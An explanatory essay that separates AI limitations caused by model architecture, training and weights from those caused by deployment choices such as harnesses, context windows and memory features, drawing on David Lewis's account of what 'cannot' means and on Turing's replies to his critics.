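# AI limits: which are built into the model and which come from how it is deployed

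## What stands between a trained model and the system people use?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each combine such a network with ordinary software that selects the text the network receives, runs the commands it writes, keeps notes between conversations and cuts off answers that run too long. People who complain that AI can't learn from its mistakes, or forgets what they told it last week, have usually used the network and this software together, so the cause could be the network's design, its training or the software around it. Depending on the cause, a fix can take minutes or years.

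### Tokens, weights and training

The network works on tokens, which are entries in a fixed list of text fragments. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) puts the typical list at 50,000 to 100,000 entries. Most are longer than a letter and shorter than a word, such as "re", but some are whole words, such as "run" and "democracy". Software replaces each fragment with its number in the list before passing the text to the network. This step alone creates a small limit. If "apple" is one token, the network receives a single number with no letters in it, so it can spell the word only if it learned the spelling from its training text.

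Weights are the numbers inside the network that are set during training and determine how it responds to any input. The architecture is the fixed plan of the computation, which specifies the layers, how they connect and what each part can take as input. Most current language models use the transformer architecture.

The weights start out random. Pretraining runs the network over a huge body of text, compares its prediction at every position with the token that really came next, and nudges the weights to reduce the total error:

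L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(next token | all tokens before it)

Here θ stands for all the weights, and the sum runs over every position in every document. A token that the network gave a probability of 1 adds nothing to the error, and one that it gave a probability of 0.001 adds about 6.9. Krishnamurthy puts the amount of training text at 1 to 20 trillion tokens. Facts end up in the weights as a side effect of the network getting better at prediction, without anyone entering them by hand. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* calls this built-in knowledge "parametric memory".

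A pretrained network has learned to continue text, not to answer questions. Post-training adjusts its weights further, using far less material than pretraining. Krishnamurthy estimates 100 million to 10 billion tokens for the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank answers, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and training pushes the model towards answers that network scores highly while penalising drift from its starting point. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer directly, and training rewards whatever led to a correct one. This kind of training also encourages a chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer.

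After training, the developer usually releases the model with frozen weights, which do not change while the model is in use. This is partly because unsupervised updating can easily make a model worse.

### One forward pass

A forward pass is a single run of the network from input to output. Each token number picks out a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the case of Meta's Llama 3, and the vectors travel up through a stack of layers. The characteristic step in each layer is attention. For the token at position t, the layer multiplies its vector by learned matrices to get a query q_t, a key k_t and a value v_t. It compares the query with the keys of all positions s up to t and mixes their values accordingly. Leaving out a scaling constant:

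a_s = exp(q_t · k_s) / Σ_r exp(q_t · k_r), output = Σ_s a_s v_s

So a token whose key matches the query well contributes more. No position can draw on a later one. Further arithmetic transforms the result and hands it to the next layer. At the top, the network turns the last position's vector h into one score for each entry in the vocabulary, and then into probabilities:

p = softmax((W h + b) / τ)

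W and b are also weights. The softmax function turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Training sets the weights, but whoever runs the model chooses the temperature τ, low for predictable text and high for varied text.

Software draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. Each step uses the model's weights without changing them. Only the text so far, and anything the network can compute from it, carries over from one token to the next.

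Earlier positions in the text don't depend on later ones, so their keys and values stay the same as the text grows. The system stores them in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them at each step. Krishnamurthy notes that the cache grows in proportion to the length of the text and can take up several gigabytes. It is loosely the model's memory of a conversation, but the weights and the text together determine everything in it. If someone deletes the cache and keeps the text, the system can rebuild it, though this takes some time and money.

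### What release adds

The context window is the text a model can read at one time. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives its maximum length as a million tokens for the company's newer models and 200,000 for others. A million tokens is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to another Anthropic guide. Everything counts towards the limit: the user's messages, images, tool results, the system prompt (standing instructions that the company or an app developer places ahead of the conversation), and the answer the model is writing, including its chain of thought. A separate cap limits output to 128,000 tokens per request. Accuracy and recall fall as the window fills.

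The harness is the software around the model that supplies its input, tools and files and calls it repeatedly. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) describes the harness of Codex, the company's coding assistant. It assembles a prompt from the instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the user's folder and the user's message. The model replies with either an answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. The model can't list the files itself, so the harness does it, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times before the model gives a final answer.

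According to Bolin, Codex sends the entire conversation again with every call, because nothing about it persists at the other end. OpenAI's interface has an option that lets a request refer to a stored earlier response, but Codex leaves it off, mainly to keep each request self-contained and to serve customers who do not want OpenAI to retain their data. Codex's lack of memory between calls is therefore a deployment choice, meaning a decision about how to run or offer a trained model. OpenAI can change it without training a new model.

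When a conversation nears the context window's limit, the harness can replace it with a shorter summary, which is called compaction. Many products also have external memory, such as notes, files or databases stored outside the model, and the harness puts text from it back into the context window. With different harnesses, two products built on the same model can feel completely different, according to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*. Anthropic warns its own testers that an evaluation of "an agent" measures the model and harness together.

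### Four layers, and who can change them

| Layer | Examples | Who can change it | Roughly how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Attention, layers, what each position can read | The developer's researchers, who must then train a new model | Years |
| Training | The values of the weights | The developer; sometimes customers | Months |
| Deployment settings | System prompt, output cap, reasoning effort, whether earlier reasoning stays in the context | The company running the model; partly its customers | Days |
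| Product features | Tools, memory files, saved instructions | The product's makers; often the user | Minutes, for a user's change |

The times are order-of-magnitude estimates and need some justification. For architecture, *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, follows Google's attempts to build networks that update some of their own weights during use. Google published the first design, Titans, in December 2024. HOPE, a model from a successor project published in November 2025, still had at most 1.3 billion weights, while Google's flagship model at the time had an estimated trillion.

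Companies usually release big new models months apart. Anthropic, for example, released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 in April. But a company can update a model much more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding company Cursor turns users' reactions into a training signal, adjusts all of its model's weights, tests the result and ships it, as often as every five hours. Customers can sometimes do further training too. Google lets them train small sets of extra weights for its Gemini models, while Anthropic does not currently offer further training through its interface.

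The best evidence that deployment problems can be fixed in days comes from Anthropic's own mistakes. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, its coding assistant, reported that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced this to three changes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, which it reversed after 34 days. It had also added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short, which lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%, and it removed the instruction after four days. The third change was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn. The assistant kept working with less and less record of why it had acted as it did, and users called it forgetful. Anthropic fixed the bug 15 days after introducing the change. The model's weights did not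 cause any of these problems, and Willison (2026) also attributed them to the harness rather than the models. Nobody outside the company could have told which was at fault, and Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problem at first.

Some limits involve more than one layer. Krishnamurthy treats the loss of text beyond the context window as a hard architectural constraint, and a transformer certainly can't attend to text it never receives. But the window's length differs fivefold among Anthropic's own models, and whether the harness saves the overflow is a product decision.

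### A corrected coding assistant

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to install a software package, and it runs npm, a common installation program. The user objects that this project always uses pnpm, a rival program. Claude Code apologises and runs pnpm. What has changed?

The correction changes the context, because the next call to the model contains everything from before, including the mistake, with the correction at the end. Attention can now draw on the words "uses pnpm, always", which makes the model more likely to write "pnpm" for as long as those words remain in the context window. Researchers call this in-context learning, which means improvement at a task from examples or instructions in the context window, with no change to the weights.

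The cache has grown by the keys and values of the new tokens. The older entries still apply because the new prompt begins with the exact old prompt, so the system processes only what the user and the assistant have added. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists a lifetime of five minutes or an hour for the entries, so they can expire while the user is at lunch. The correction is still available afterward because Claude Code keeps a transcript on the user's computer and sends the text again.

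Whether a user's correction carries over to next week's session depends on whether it was saved to a file. Claude Code starts each session with an empty conversation. By default, according to Anthropic's documentation, the assistant can save notes in a folder on the user's machine, and one of the four types, "feedback", is for corrections. It doesn't save something every time. If it saves this correction, the next session begins with the first 200 lines (or 25 kilobytes) of an index of such notes, and the model can open the full note when it seems relevant. The notes aren't shared with a colleague on another computer, and the user can switch them off in a menu. The user could instead write the rule into a project file that the whole team shares, though Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* says that edits to that file do not apply mid-session. Either way, the rule is added to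 the context as text, and the model may still fail to follow it. A user who needs a guarantee has to write a script that the harness runs regardless of the model's output.

A company's servers may hold a copy as well. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Data usage*, if a consumer allows training on their data, the company can keep it for five years and use it for new models. Otherwise, it keeps the data for 30 days. It doesn't train on business customers' conversations unless they opt in. Cursor's five-hour cycle is a clear counterexample to Krishnamurthy's claim that developers update weights only with curated data and paid annotators' labels, never with ordinary users' preferences. In that cycle, a user's annoyed reply could presumably help to change the weights by the evening. But the reply would be a tiny part of billions of tokens, and every customer shares the model, so it might make the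 assistant slightly less likely to annoy people without teaching it which installer the user's project uses.

Correcting the model's mistake does not change its weights. If it receives the original request again without the correction, the transcript or a note, it is exactly as likely to run npm as it was the first time.

### Three claims

Proponents of the "no learning" claim contrast models with a new employee who grows into an expert. Goedecke writes in *What's so hard about continuous learning?* that models are "always exactly as capable as the first moment you use them". Proponents of the "no memory" claim say that saved notes don't count, because a model that relies on them is like the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Both Goedecke and Transformer make this comparison. Proponents of the "no introspection" claim say that when a model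 describes its thinking or explains an answer, it is only producing the kind of thing people write about themselves, with no access to the computation behind the answer.

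## What does it mean to say that a system cannot do something?

People who argue about whether an AI system can do something often agree on how the software works but disagree about which parts of it to treat as fixed. The meaning of "cannot" depends on that choice, as the philosopher David Lewis explained while defending the possibility of time travel.

*The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (Lewis, 1976) argues that to say something can happen is to say that it is compatible with certain facts, and that context determines which facts. Lewis writes that he can speak Finnish and an ape can't, because speaking Finnish is compatible with the facts about his throat and nervous system but not with those about the ape's. But he warns against taking him to Helsinki as an interpreter, because he has never learned the language, and in that context he can't speak Finnish. Both statements about Lewis are true,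 but the second takes more facts into account.

Lewis's main example is Tim, who travels back to 1920, buys a rifle and lies in wait in 1921 to kill his grandfather, who in fact died in bed in 1957. Tim can kill him given the rifle, his training and a clear shot from twenty yards, but he can't given that the grandfather survived. Lewis allows either set of facts, as long as people don't switch between them partway through an argument.

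### Facts held fixed

Call the features that a "cannot" claim assumes will stay as they are its facts held fixed, or F for short. Lewis's idea then becomes a pair of definitions:

S cannot do X given F: no system that shares the facts F with S does X.

S can do X given F: at least one system that shares the facts F with S does X.

Suppose F contains only the fact that S is a transformer. Then "S cannot do X" is a claim about every possible transformer, whatever its size, training, prompt or tools. If F also includes the exact weights, the claim covers one model, though still under every prompt and in every harness. If F includes the harness, the settings and the prompt as well, the claim covers little more than what someone saw on one afternoon. Each added fact leaves fewer systems for the claim to be about, so adding facts weakens it. Where G contains everything in F and more:

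cannot do X given F ⇒ cannot do X given G

can do X given G ⇒ can do X given F

Neither implication holds in reverse. If G includes every detail of a run, even the random numbers that picked each token, then no system can do anything except what it did. Lewis accuses fatalists of doing roughly this. He says they take facts that nobody counts when saying what a person can do, such as facts about the future, and disguise them as facts that do count.

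F in these definitions should always include the laws of nature and the ordinary facts about how brains and computers work. Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, points out that speaking Finnish is logically compatible with never having learned it, since no rule of logic prevents a man from waking up fluent. Garrett also notes that his speaking Finnish is compatible with Trump being President, and finds it absurd to conclude that he can speak Finnish relative to that fact. On the definitions above, that conclusion is true but uninformative, because a "can" claim tells us little when few facts are held fixed.

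"Does X" must also mean more than doing X once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives Anthony Kenny's example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime. Language models pick their tokens partly at random, so they have many lucky successes. By the workable standard in *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a model has a capability if its average score over many questions and prompts stays well above a baseline and small changes of wording don't destroy it.

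Garrett quotes an objection from the philosopher James Van Cleve that is harder to answer. Van Cleve objected that Lewis's account gives no answer to whether a man threatened by a crocodile can escape, all things considered, because he can escape relative to some facts but not others. Garrett thinks Lewis would accept this. The objection is less damaging than it sounds, because the man's situation makes it obvious that he should hold fixed whatever he can't change in the next few seconds.

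### The mistake and its mirror image

The commonest bad argument about the limits of AI goes like this:

1. In every test so far, S failed to do X.
2. All of those tests held G fixed: the weights, but also the prompt, the tools, the length limit and so on.
3. So S cannot do X given G.
4. So S cannot do X given F, where F is only the weights, or only the architecture.

The step to 3 is ordinary induction, and with enough tests it is often reasonable. The step to 4 reverses the first arrow, so it needs another premise: that nothing in G outside F caused the failure. People rarely state this premise, though they could often test it by changing a fact in G outside F and trying again. The dispute over the perceptron, an early neural network, centered on a step of this kind.

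Suppose a user tells Claude Code to install packages with pnpm, and a week later it runs npm again. The user may conclude that language models can't retain a correction. But the model's weights were frozen during those sessions, and no note of the correction was saved. The conclusion might still be right about the weights, which the correction did not change, but it is wrong about the product, because one line in a file could have changed the result without any change to the model.

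The mirror image starts from a success:

1. Some system that shares F with S does X: a newer version, say, or the same model with better tools.
2. So S can do X given F.
3. So S can do X given G, which is to say as it stands now.

Here the second arrow runs backwards. Someone who took Lewis to Helsinki as an interpreter would be making this mistake. A software developer makes the same mistake by assuming that, because Claude Code keeps notes on corrections, a bare call to the same model will too. The missing premise is that nothing in G outside F gets in the way, which is usually easy to check by trying S.

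Many public arguments contain both mistakes. A critic says that AI can't learn, thinking of a recent chatbot, and an enthusiast replies that it can, thinking of a research prototype. Both are right about the system they have in mind but wrongly think they have refuted the other.

Philosophers have names for some common choices of facts. A trained tennis player with no racket, miles from a court, has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability, which requires everything needed for the serve to be in place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes Kadri Vihvelin's distinction between narrow abilities, which depend only on what someone is like inside, and wide abilities, which also depend on the surroundings. Two copies of the same weights have the same narrow abilities, even if only one runs with a folder of notes.

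### When a failed test misleads

Psychologists face a similar problem when they test people. Following the linguist Noam Chomsky, they separate competence from performance. Cheating can let a student perform well without being competent, and panic can make a competent student perform badly. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) defines both terms in a way that avoids assuming a machine has knowledge in the human sense. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches the standard for success on a task, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

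Millière and Rathkopf complain that AI researchers apply the distinction in only one direction. Researchers readily suspect that a good score came from memorised answers, but are much slower to suspect that a bad score hides an ability. Millière and Rathkopf use the term auxiliary oversight for the assumption that failing a test of an ability always shows that the ability is missing. This assumption leaves out auxiliary factors, which are things outside the ability being tested that make a system fail. They describe three kinds of auxiliary factor.

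A system may fail a test because the task demands something beyond the ability being tested. Hu and Frank (2024) used two methods to test whether language models are sensitive to grammar. One was to show a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which was the better English sentence, 1 or 2. The other was to compare the probabilities that the model assigned to the two sentences. The second method gave different and often better results, across models of several sizes. Answering questions about grammar is a separate skill from tracking grammar, just as native speakers can use a tense without knowing its name.

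The second kind of limit is on how much computation the model can do during the test. Geiping and colleagues (2025) built an experimental model that can pass its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before answering, without writing any intermediate text. One test question described someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few passes, the model favoured "jars", but after more passes it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". The weights and the question were the same throughout. A researcher who had allowed only a few passes could have concluded that the model lacked the common sense to answer.

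The third is interference between mechanisms inside the network. Nanda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on modular addition (clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2). The network first memorised the sums in its training data. It then developed a general method that works for any sum, but still did badly on new sums because the memorised answers interfered. Its score improved only after further training removed them. Judged by its scores alone, the network would have seemed only to memorise for some time after it had developed the general method. Nanda and colleagues could tell the difference because they examined the network's internal computation.

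Interference seems a weaker excuse than the other two. Hu and Frank changed only the test, and Geiping and colleagues changed only a setting, but removing memorised sums changes the network's weights. Philosophers discuss a related case, a crystal glass stuffed with packing material, which is still fragile although it won't break when struck. But the packing can be removed without altering the glass. If we hold the weights fixed when judging what the network can do, the half-trained network can't add reliably, even though part of it has the right method.

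People can also disagree about which factors count as auxiliary. Webb and colleagues (2023) found that language models match or beat the average person at letter puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell (2024) then shuffled the alphabet and found that the models did worse, which they took as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do badly without a tool that runs code, such as a Python interpreter. People have to count too, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page. The reply works only if counting is not part of analogy. Millière and Rathkopf say it isn't, and their general rule is to ask whether the failure comes from the parts of the system that explain its successes. The rule is good but hard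 to apply to large models, because people mostly don't know which parts those are.

A more practical approach is to supply the suspected missing piece and measure again. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, does this by breaking a task X into prerequisites and intervening on them:

Cap(X; a) = P(X succeeds | do(prerequisites = a))

The "do" means that the experimenter sets the prerequisites instead of observing how the model handles them. Leaving them alone measures the model's "natural" capability, supplying them correctly measures its "intrinsic" capability, and supplying false ones measures its "resilience". Suppose a model answers 40% of questions about charts correctly, and 90% when someone reads out the axis labels for it. Then most of its failures came from misreading the labels. If the score stays at 40%, the failures have another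 cause. But the method corrects only for the prerequisites the experimenter has listed, so forgetting one reintroduces auxiliary oversight.

Supplying missing pieces can also go too far, since any system will pass a test if the help includes the answer. The phrase "ideal conditions" sets no clear limit on this help. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) addresses this by defining capability as the set of targets a system can reach within a stated budget of work and a stated limit on its input. It defines assistance as any change to the input that reduces the work needed, or improves the result for the same work, without changing what the system has stored. Extra passes through the layers are therefore a bigger budget, while a worked example in the prompt is assistance. A claim that a model "can" do something should mention any extra budget or assistance the model relied on.

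### Turing's critics

Two of the three claims about language models predate the models by about seventy years. Turing (1950) listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream, but also learning from experience and being the subject of its own thought.

Turing wrote that people usually offered no support for these claims, and he suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen. Those machines were ugly, each did one narrow job, and they were useless for anything slightly different, so people concluded that all machines must be like this. He compared this to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. In the terms used above, the evidence came from machines that had many facts in common, but the conclusion was about all machines. Turing identified small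 storage as one of the facts responsible. Until shortly before he wrote, machines that could store a thousand digits were very rare. He thought the complaint that machines lack variety in their behaviour was only a way of saying that they lack storage.

Gonçalves's *Can machines think?* reconstructs a dispute that began in 1946, when the physicist Douglas Hartree protested in *The Times* against the phrase "electronic brain". In a book published in 1949, Hartree wrote that such equipment cannot think for itself, because the designer and the operator have to do all the thinking beforehand. He quoted Ada Lovelace, who had written a century earlier that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a planned mechanical computer, could do only what people knew how to order it to do. But Hartree added that this did not rule out building equipment that could learn, although the machines built or planned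 at the time did not seem able to.

Turing quoted the addition in 1950 and agreed with it. It is a good example of how to state a limit because it specifies which machines it covers and leaves the question open for others. Turing added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed and a suitable program it could imitate any digital machine that did learn. He wrote that it was therefore quite possible that the Engine had that property "in a sense". Without this qualification, he would have been treating what the Engine could do with more resources as something it could already do. Nobody had given it enough storage or speed, and Babbage never finished building it.

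Turing had distinguished a machine's limits from the way people used it even earlier. In a 1947 lecture, which Gonçalves quotes, he granted that people had so far given computers only jobs worked out in detail in advance. "But is it necessary that they should always be used in such a manner?" he asked. He proposed letting the machine alter its own instructions. He attributed the inability to learn to how people ran computers, which is close to what "deployment choice" means for a language model.

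He also noticed that explaining how a machine might do X seldom impressed his critics, because any mechanical method struck them as "rather base". Millière and Rathkopf find the same attitude among some critics of language models, who treat any difference from the human method as proof that the ability isn't genuine. If X by definition requires a brain, no computer can do X, but this follows from the definition and can't be tested by experiment.

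### Two objections

Someone might object that this makes "cannot" useless, because any limit could be removed if we allow enough to change. Even Lewis's ape might speak Finnish after enough surgery.

A few limits do survive any change. Turing discusses his own proof that a digital computer, even with unlimited storage and time, will fail on some questions of the form "will this machine ever answer yes?" Mathematicians have also proved limits for transformers, which hold as long as the architecture stays the same. But the objection holds for most of what people say language models can't do, because those limits would go away if somebody changed something. It doesn't account for how much work the change would take, which ranges from writing a sentence in a prompt to doing a decade of research.

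The opposite objection is that people only ever use a model in some deployment, so only the deployed limit matters. For many purposes this is correct. A lawyer deciding whether to rely on a chatbot for tomorrow's filing doesn't need to know what the model might do when run with different software. Missing the deadline is just as bad whether the software dropped page 40 or the network could not understand it.

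However, the same weights usually run in many products at once, and van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Large Language Models* that an ability missing from a bare model may appear once it has a harness. In one of their examples, models failed to coordinate at Hanabi, a cooperative card game, but played reasonably once given explicit steps for reasoning and checking. Van Duijn and colleagues compare a harness's stored notes to a person's notebook, which some philosophers count as part of that person's memory if the person consults it reliably. Whether or not that is right, it was true both that the model couldn't play Hanabi and that the system could.

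Limits that come from deployment can also change quickly. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning level and raised it again 34 days later, so some statements about what the product could do were true for only about a month. That is long enough for the lawyer, but not for someone writing a law or planning a career around what AI can't do.

### How much would the change cost?

Both objections have a point because both leave out the price of the change. A useful claim about a limit would include it:

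cost of X for S = the price of the cheapest change after which S reliably does X

Lewis came close to this in notes found after his death. Garrett reports that Lewis's later view was that someone is able to do something if there is no obstacle to it. An obstacle is something that causes failure and "wouldn't go away if things were just a little different". This leaves open how much difference counts as "a little", and one answer is a scale of how much money or effort it would take to make the thing possible. Garrett objects that the later view can't explain why nobody can sit and stand at the same time, since no obstacle causes the failure. The scale can include such cases at the very top, because no amount of money or effort would make them possible.

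| Cheapest change that works | Example | A more accurate way to say "it can't" |
|---|---|---|
| The test | Comparing the probabilities of two sentences instead of asking which is better | "The test missed it" |
| The prompt or the amount of computation | More passes through the layers for the question about lamps | "It didn't, with this prompt and budget" |
| The software around the model | Counting with a Python interpreter | "This product can't" |
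| The weights | Clearing out memorised sums | "This model can't without more training" |
| The architecture | Refining an answer over extra passes, in a model with a fixed stack of layers | "Models of this design can't" |
| Nothing would work | Turing's questions about what other machines will do | "No computer can" |

The order usually holds, but a short round of extra training can take less work than building an elaborate harness. *The Master Key Hypothesis* divides capabilities more simply into "latent" ones, which prompting or steering can bring out, and "absent" ones, which require training. (Steering means altering a model's internal values while it runs.) This division is useful, but it puts a problem that an afternoon of fine-tuning can fix in the same category as one that requires a new generation of models.

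The effort needed to overcome a limit depends a lot on exactly how the limit is worded. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A". For instance, it can name a celebrity's parent but can't name the celebrity when given the parent. If both facts are in the context window, models reverse them without difficulty. The claim that a model "cannot reverse a stated fact" is therefore false, though it often cannot reliably reverse a fact it learned in training. Pasting in the fact fixes a single case with almost no effort, but only a user who already has the fact can do this, and that user has little reason to ask.

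It is easier to show that a system can do something with a given amount of effort than to show that it cannot. If a system reliably succeeds at a task after an easy change, that proves the task takes no more effort than the change did. A hundred failures after a hundred easy changes prove much less, because someone may later find one that works. Only a proof can establish the minimum effort needed, and only for systems that meet its assumptions. Claims that a system cannot do something therefore tend to age worse than claims that it can, and they should state both their date and the level of effort they cover.

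Anyone who says that a system cannot do something should also specify who would be trying to change the system. A customer who uses a closed model through a website can't alter its weights, so a limit in the weights can be permanent for them. The developer can alter the weights in its next training run. If the weights are free to download, anyone with suitable hardware can try to remove the limit, and it may take only a weekend.

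## Do language models lack memory?

"Memory" can mean four different things in a language model, and people who say models have none usually mean only one or two of them.

For a language model, "memory" can mean the knowledge in the weights, the context window with its key-value cache, external memory, or consolidation, the process of moving recent experience into lasting knowledge. Transformer says models may hold more raw knowledge than 100,000 people combined, and Anthropic describes the context window as the model's "working memory".

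The brain uses two systems to consolidate memories. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, stores new experiences quickly, in groups of neurons that overlap very little. The neocortex, the outer layer, adjusts its connections slowly. *Transformer* compares the neocortex to an artificial neural network and argues that language models have nothing that does the job of the hippocampus. External memory arguably does that job quite well, since saving one file doesn't overwrite another, but models lack a way to transfer what is in the files into their weights.

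| Kind of memory | One bare call to a model | ChatGPT or Claude in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge in the weights | Yes | Yes, the same knowledge |
| Context window and cache | Yes, for that call | Yes, and the software supplies the conversation again at every turn |
| External memory | No, unless the caller pastes in notes | Yes, unless someone switches it off |
| Consolidation | No | Into better notes, yes; into the weights, only if the company trains a later model on users' chats |

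### What does "stateless" mean?

Developers send text to Claude through an interface named the Messages API. By default it is stateless, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, so a developer has to send the whole conversation with every request, as Codex does with OpenAI's interface. In symbols:

reply = f(weights, text of this request, random draws)

Yesterday's conversation can affect a model's reply only if someone includes it in the text given to the model. Anthropic lets developers write Claude's side of that conversation themselves. If they add a reply recommending a hotel in Lima, Claude can continue as if it had made the recommendation, because it has no record of its own to check.

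Models need not be stateless, because a company can put the same weights behind a service that keeps the conversation. Anthropic introduced one, message threads, on 2 November 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. Its servers hold the conversation and the developer sends only the new messages, although a thread expires five minutes after the last request. OpenAI describes each request for text as "independent and stateless", but it stores responses for 30 days by default and offers developers conversations that last longer, across sessions and devices. The same weights can therefore be used to continue a conversation for months if the service stores it, whereas the default Messages API doesn't keep the conversation between requests.

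When a server stores the conversation, the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the network still needs all of the text. OpenAI charges for the earlier tokens as input even when the developer sends only a reference to them. The key-value cache doesn't remove the need for the text, since the system can rebuild the cache from it.

### How ChatGPT and Claude write and reuse notes

ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, wrote notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI's *Dreaming* acknowledges that ChatGPT forgot anything not in the notes, and that the notes became outdated. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reviews past chats and records what seems useful without being asked. The 2026 version also updates notes as time passes, so that a planned trip is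 later recorded as a past one. OpenAI illustrates the problem of outdated notes with a user who is back in California after the trip, asks for takeaway food that is still open, and gets a list of all-night places in Singapore.

Claude's older memory system updated a summary of the user's chats every 24 hours. The current one saves individual topics during the chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, so if a deadline moves, the next conversation can start from the new date. Each topic is a short file that the user can open and edit. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user who corrects a company's old name in one file so that later conversations get it right. By default Claude doesn't save notes on health, religion or politics, and it never saves government ID numbers or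 immigration status.

A long-standing user's history is too big to include in the model's input every time, so the software must select from it. Depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved notes, files and connected apps such as Gmail. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for this material only when it is likely to improve the answer. On paid plans, Claude can search past chats by retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds passages related to a question and adds them to the model's input. A search inside a project covers only that project.

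The selected material then has to reach the model. Claude's search is a tool call, so its results go into the context window. The companies say less about how saved notes reach the model, but they probably also go through the context window, since all users share the same weights. ChatGPT lists some of its sources below the answer, though OpenAI warns that the list may not include everything that influenced the answer.

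Whether any of this happens depends on settings. Claude's memory is on by default for individual subscribers and off by default for company accounts, so Claude may remember the same person at home but not at work. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for longer office tasks, shares its notes with the chat app when it runs in the cloud but uses no notes when it runs on the user's own computer.

A fact can also get lost if the software never saves it, if the software fails to select it later, or if the model receives it but doesn't use it. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own scores, which don't separate these causes. ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and its accuracy over time rose from 52.2% to 75.1%.

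Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a feature for developers that comes closer to consolidation. Claude reads a store of notes together with up to 100 past sessions and writes a new store, merging duplicates and replacing outdated entries. This takes minutes to hours and leaves the old store intact, so the developer can discard a bad result. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem found in *Learning on the Job* (2026) that notes can make a model with frozen weights better at its tasks. But the experience is still stored as text, which the model has to read again each time. Only some experimental architectures write new experience into weights during use.

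### What does a long context cost?

If everything has to go through the context window, the simplest memory system would send the user's entire history with every message. The main obstacle is the size of the cache.

Take a model with 80 layers and 8 key-value heads in each, which is the shape of the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3. (Heads are copies of the attention step that run side by side within a layer.) For every token, each of these heads stores a key and a value. Both are lists of 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes:

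2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes ≈ 0.33 MB per token

A token is about four characters of English, so the cache takes up roughly 80,000 times as much space as the text. The cache for a million-token conversation would take about 328 GB, more than twice the 140 GB that this model's weights take at the same precision. Storing that cache would require five Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory. Each conversation needs its own cache, although thousands of users can share one copy of the weights.

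Computation also grows with the length of the text. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text of n tokens requires about n²/2 comparisons per head, and a text ten times as long requires a hundred times as many. In this model, which has 64 query heads, attention requires as much arithmetic as everything else combined at around the 53,000th token, and about 19 times as much at the millionth.

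None of this sets a maximum length. The amount of hardware needed rises smoothly with length, and designers can reduce it. Llama's designers did so by letting eight query heads share each key-value head; without this, the cache for a million tokens would take 2.6 TB. The length of a context window therefore depends on how much the company is willing to spend and how long the training texts were. Sometimes the limit is only a product setting. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 500,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.8 in the chat app, while developers get a million from the same model.

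Prices suggest that long contexts have become fairly cheap to serve. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* announced a flat rate per token. At $5 per million tokens, a 900,000-token request costs $4.50 and a 9,000-token request costs 4.5 cents. Anthropic does charge extra for prompts above 100,000 tokens on Claude Haiku 5.5, its small model. It doesn't publish its models' architectures, and the flat rate could reflect a much smaller cache than Llama's or an average over all customers. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, rereading text from the cache costs 10 cents per million tokens, a twentieth of the normal price.

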